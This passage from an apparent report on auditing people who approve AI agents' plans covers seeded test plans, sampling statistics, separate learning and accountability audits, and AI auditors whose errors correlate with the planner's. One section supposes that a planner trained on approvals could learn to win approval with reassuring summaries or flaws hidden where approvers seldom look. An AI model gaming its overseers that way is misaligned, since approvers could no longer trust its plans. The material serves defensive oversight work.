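A panel drawn from the approvers, the team that runs the affected systems and the risk department then checks the coding, as in a LOSA. The panel codes the invoice problem as a threat and her failure to notice it as an error. If the written approval standard did not require approvers to check what else uses a database, the panel removes the error but records a gap in the standard.

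The FAA considers threat and error management suitable for other high-risk jobs if experts in the job first identify its typical threats and errors. For approvers, the threats might include a plan that covers too many files, has no way to undo a step, or lists as passed a test that was never run.

The panel also compares the approved plan with the log of what the AI system did. The research institute Data & Society (2026) points out that an agent can fail both when it turns a goal into a plan and when it carries out the plan. An approver is not responsible for an agent that departs from a sound plan, but auditors who read only the plans would miss the departure.

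### What the real cases might show

Suppose the 300 random approvals turn out like this, counting an approver as able to explain a plan if she scores at least 4 of the 6 points:

| | Approver could explain the plan | Approver could not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second expert would have approved it | 228 | 60 | 288 |
| Second expert would not have approved it | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Total | 233 | 67 | 300 |

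Approvers let through a flawed plan in 4 percent of cases, with a 95 percent interval of about 2 to 7 percent. Across 11,400 monthly approvals, that would be roughly 260 to 780 flawed plans. The true interval is slightly wider, because each approver contributes about five of the 300 cases.

The 60 sound plans that approvers could not explain would never have appeared in complaints or incident reports. Together with the seven flawed plans that approvers could not explain, they make up 22 percent of the sample. Each of the five flawed plans that approvers could explain may instead reflect a reasonable disagreement between two people who had both read the plan.

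The 100 high-risk approvals need a separate flaw rate. If seven are flawed, the confidence interval runs from about 3 to 14 percent. Adding them to the other 300 without weighting would overstate the flaw rate for approvals in general.

The sample of refused plans can be used to estimate the share of flawed plans that approvers catch. If the second experts would also have refused 30 of the 40 plans in that sample, about 450 of the month's 600 refusals were justified. Approvers would then have stopped about 450 flawed plans and approved about 456, a catch rate of about 50 percent. This estimate depends on what the second experts consider a flaw.

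### Seeded bags at airports

Seeded cases avoid that weakness because the people who plant a flaw know it is there. Airports already test their security staff this way. Software called threat image projection adds pre-recorded X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives to the scans of 1 to 4 percent of passengers' bags. When a screener presses a button to report a suspicious item, the software immediately shows whether it was a test. If it was, she examines the bag again without the added image, since the bag might contain a real threat.

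Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1,199,838 of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The researchers compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found the item in 79 percent of the covert tests and did better on the projected images, so the projected-image results overstated how many real items they would find.

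Still, screeners who detected more of the projected images also found more of the real items. Each standard deviation increase in projected-image detection raised the odds of finding a real item by almost half. An earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite found a moderate correlation in one dataset and none in another, so the link may not hold everywhere.

To compare individual screeners, the airport needed an average of 125 tests per screener for a reliability of 0.7 and 214 for 0.8, the level that decisions about individuals call for. The number needed for 0.7 rose from 93 to 189 during the study, because most screeners came to detect nearly everything and the differences between them shrank. They may have become more skilled or learned to recognise the images. The researchers advise replacing the easiest images when the average detection rate approaches 90 percent.

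### Sixty seeded plans

If the approvers catch 42 of the 60 seeded flaws, the catch rate is 70 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 58 to 80 percent. That would be far better than the rate among Anthropic's testers, who refused one dangerous command in seven. It would also be higher than the 50 percent estimated from the real plans, perhaps because the seeded flaws are easier to spot than real ones, as at the airport, or because the second experts are too strict.

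One test per approver a month is too few to show who is good at the job. At that rate, collecting 214 tests for each approver would take almost 18 years. It would still take three years if 3 percent of plans were tests, which is about the airport's rate. The organisation can measure the group's performance within a month, but it should not rank individuals on these results.

The tests also have to look real. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that projected images sometimes contain visible artefacts or show implausible scenarios. A plan that a person wrote from scratch might stand out among thousands written by an AI system. Changing a single detail in one of the system's own plans, such as a folder name or an account number, would be safer. Twelve kinds of flaw with five examples each would be more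 informative than 60 versions of the same mistake.

Approvers should not be able to predict when they will be tested. If everyone received exactly one test a month, an approver could relax after hers. If each plan instead has a one-in-200 chance of being replaced by a test, about 37 percent of approvers who review 200 plans a month will see no tests in a given month, and some will see more than one. The software must be unable to carry out a test plan, even after someone approves it. If the test is a copy of a real plan with a flaw added, the approver also has to review the original afterwards.

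### Telling staff about the tests

Seeding hides which plans are tests, but the organisation can be open about the practice itself. The airport's screeners knew that the system was monitoring their performance. Approvers could receive a letter a month in advance, signed by management and their own representatives, with these terms:

- about one plan in 200 will be a test during the coming year;
- no test plan can run;
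- approvers will learn that a plan was a test as soon as they have decided on it;
- the organisation will report the results only for the whole group;
- approvers should report every flawed plan as real, even if they suspect a test.

The last term matters because an approver who assumes an alarming plan is a test might refuse it and tell nobody. Approvers without a union could elect representatives to sign the letter.

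People who expect tests will probably read more carefully, so a single month of seeding would make them look better than usual. If the organisation seeds plans all year, the extra care may become approvers' normal practice. Regular tests could also help because people are worse at spotting things that rarely occur, though one test in 200 plans may be too few for that.

### Anonymous learning and individual accountability

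Anonymity should bring franker answers, but it would also shield an approver who approves every plan without scrutiny. The organisation can have both learning and accountability by running two kinds of audit and keeping them separate.

| | Learning track | Accountability track |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | The 300 random approvals and 60 seeded plans | The 100 high-risk approvals, and any plan that led to harm or a complaint |
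| Names | The interviewer removes them before scoring | Reviewers' findings go on the approver's file |
| Interview | Voluntary, and nobody outside the track sees the answers | Compulsory, and the answers count |
| Who runs it | A group that approvers trust, inside or outside the organisation | Managers, with reviewers from other teams |
| Possible results | Changes to the planning system, the approval standard or the workload | Coaching, a retest or loss of the right to approve plans |

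Only the interview on the learning track needs LOSA's kind of protection, since the plan and the decision are on file anyway.

The accountability track can also deter carelessness. The auditors review a fifth of the 500 high-risk approvals, and an approver makes about eight high-risk approvals a month. If she is careless with all eight, the chance that the auditors review at least one is about 83 percent. A single bad score should not end an approver's career, because reviewers often disagree. Managers should look for a pattern, send the cases to outside reviewers and let the approver respond.

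The learning track can protect what an approver said about a plan, but it cannot hide her identity from people with access to the logs. The accountability track may therefore review a randomly sampled plan only if an ordinary trigger, such as a failure or a complaint, separately prompts the review.

If the second expert finds a plan that could still do serious harm, she must raise the alarm at once, as a LOSA observer would, and report the plan without naming the approver. Managers can then look up the name, however. Approvers will fear the random sample if managers are allowed to punish them, but under a ban on punishment the organisation may have to keep relying on someone it knows to be careless. A reasonable compromise would be to allow action against approvers only for deliberate misconduct and to state this exception in the letter.

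*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) recommends non-punitive audits that cover every level of the organisation, which here would include the managers who set the approvers' workload. An approver with 200 plans a month has at most 48 minutes for each, while the second expert takes 90 minutes. If many approvers cannot explain what they approved, the first remedy might be to give them fewer plans.

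The auditors also need checks. Laux warns that outside auditors may go easy on a client in the hope of being hired again. Rotating them would reduce this temptation, but new auditors have less experience. The coordinator can measure the auditors' accuracy using the seeded plans among the cases they review.

### Plans that adapt to the approver

Unlike the thunderstorms that pilots avoid, a planning system might adapt to past decisions if its developers train it on which plans people approved. Training would then reward whatever wins approval, which could be a sounder plan, a more reassuring summary or a plan whose flaws are where approvers seldom look. This could happen without any intention to deceive.

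Human approvers who rely on the planner's own summary could miss flaws in the plan, as AI code reviewers have missed bugs. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which these reviewers trusted misleading change descriptions or code comments and missed bugs as a result.

A sample shows how often approvers let through flawed plans from the current version of the planner, counting only flaws the auditors can recognise. The result becomes outdated when the planner changes, and later audits may be slow to reveal a rise in flawed approvals. With 300 approvals in each audit, a rise from 4 to 10 percent would usually be statistically significant, but a rise from 4 to 6 percent usually would not.

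The main safeguard is to keep approval decisions, audit findings and seeded cases out of the planner's training. Approvers also need evidence from sources other than the planner, such as a list of affected files from separate software or the result of a trial run. Testers could try to write harmful but persuasive plans, and the organisation could use the ones that fool approvers as seeded cases.

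### Auditors who understand no more than the approver

Most LOSA observers are pilots who know what a good landing approach looks like. Perhaps no one knows as well what a good plan looks like when it has hundreds of steps across a dozen systems. If the expert who re-examines a plan misses the same flaw as the approver, the audit will record the approval as sound.

The audit shows whether approvers can explain what they approved and how often two experts reach the same decision. Cases seeded with known flaws show how many of those flaws approvers catch, but none of these results prove that the plans were safe.

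The second expert therefore needs advantages the approver lacked. She has more time, and she could run the plan in a copy of the system. Better displays may help, but the organisation should test them first. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface that set out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

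If neither the approver nor the second expert can explain a plan, the organisation should refuse it or have the planner divide it into parts that someone can explain.

### One flaw in thousands of plans

Sixty pilots have different habits, so one pilot's odd mistake usually isn't repeated by the others. All 12,000 plans may come from one model, though, so a single false assumption about how refunds work could affect every plan that involves a refund.

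Sampling is good at finding these flaws if they are common enough. If a flaw appears in 1 percent of approved plans, a random sample of 300 approvals has a 95 percent chance of including at least one example. But a sample from the middle of a quarter will not include a flaw that appears only in plans for the quarter's last day.

An organisation that discovers a flaw can search all its stored plans for the same mistake, whereas an airline cannot search past flights for a cross-check that no instrument recorded. The organisation should note which version of the planner wrote each plan, try new versions on a small share of the work first, and be able to return to the old version if a new one is faulty.

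### Harm before the audit

An audit examines plans after someone has approved them, and the random sample covers fewer than 3 percent of approvals. If one plan will wipe a company's only copy of its records, the audit will almost certainly miss it or reach it too late.

The sample can show how often approvers overlook an irreversible step, especially if some seeded flaws involve one. That helps the organisation decide how much to rely on approval. To prevent harm from the steps approvers miss, the organisation needs controls that operate before or while the plan runs, such as backups, limits on what the AI system can delete or spend, and a delay before any irreversible step takes effect.

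It could also require a second approver for the 500 or so high-risk plans. If each approver catches 70 percent of flaws independently, both will miss only 9 percent. If they miss exactly the same flaws, that figure rises to 30 percent. Two approvers who both trust the planner's summary are likely to be closer to 30 percent.

### AI systems as auditors

An AI auditor could read every plan instead of a sample. Yang and colleagues tested how well AI systems find bugs in 1,000 changes to open-source software, each containing a bug confirmed by people. The best system, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, found 71.9 percent of the bugs within its five highest-ranked comments. Five months of model development had raised the best score from 47.7 percent, so newer models probably do better still. A review took about ten minutes and cost about $3. At that price, reviewing 12,000 plans a month would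 cost about $36,000.

The researchers add that people and the best system together would catch 82.1 percent of the bugs. This figure depends on how they built the test, because human reviewers had caught half of the bugs at the time and so score 50 percent by definition. A more useful figure is the 64.2 percent of bugs missed by human reviewers that the system found, though it also missed about a fifth of those they had caught.

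Performance fell by up to 25.5 percent on code from two large company repositories, where finding a bug more often required knowledge of the wider project. Errors in an organisation's plans may be hard to find for the same reason. The invoice program in the invented case appears nowhere in the plan, so an AI auditor would find it only by looking at the company's other systems.

Two smaller results also support this. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 draft financial figures, some with one planted error, and let it look up lines in the original statements. Claude caught a third of the errors with one lookup and all of them with nine, which was enough to check every line. In an example from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), an AI judge flagged an answer once it could see three more passages. An AI auditor therefore needs access to the systems a plan will change and enough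 time to inspect them.

Yang and colleagues' test cannot show how often the AI reviewers raised false alarms, because every change in it contained a bug. *PROBE* (2026) reports that only about 7 percent of AI agents' findings matched bugs that software maintainers later fixed. A panel of AI agents judged most of the other findings to be real bugs too, but the panel might have made the same mistakes as the agents it was checking.

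The main reason for caution is that an auditing model may share the planner's mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model acting as judge overrates less accurate models, especially those from its own family, because it accepts wrong answers it would also have given. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. A better auditor would catch more flaws overall, but the flaws it missed could increasingly be ones the planner also missed.

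Buying the AI auditor from another company may not solve this. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that the errors of AI judges from different providers were about as correlated as those of judges from the same provider. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that specialised decision models also tended to err in the same cases as general language models. Approval of a plan by three AI auditors may therefore be little stronger evidence than approval by one.

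People can add to what agents find. In *PROBE*, the agents found similar kinds of bugs to one another. They more often found subtle logic errors, while people more often fixed visible failures and software that did not behave as described.

An AI auditor could therefore rank all 11,400 approvals by how suspicious they look, as in the study of emergency records. People would read the most suspicious approvals and also the random sample of 300, without seeing the auditor's verdicts on the sample. If the auditor had flagged 8 of the 12 flawed plans in that sample, its catch rate would be 67 percent, but the confidence interval would run from about 39 to 86 percent, so the organisation would need several audits or many more seeded plans to measure the rate well. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* recommends calibrating each pair of model and judge against known answers, so the organisation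 should repeat the test whenever it replaces the planner or the auditor.

All this research concerns flaws in code, figures and answers. Judging whether an approver understood a plan is a different task, and people should keep scoring the interviews until someone has tested AI systems on it.
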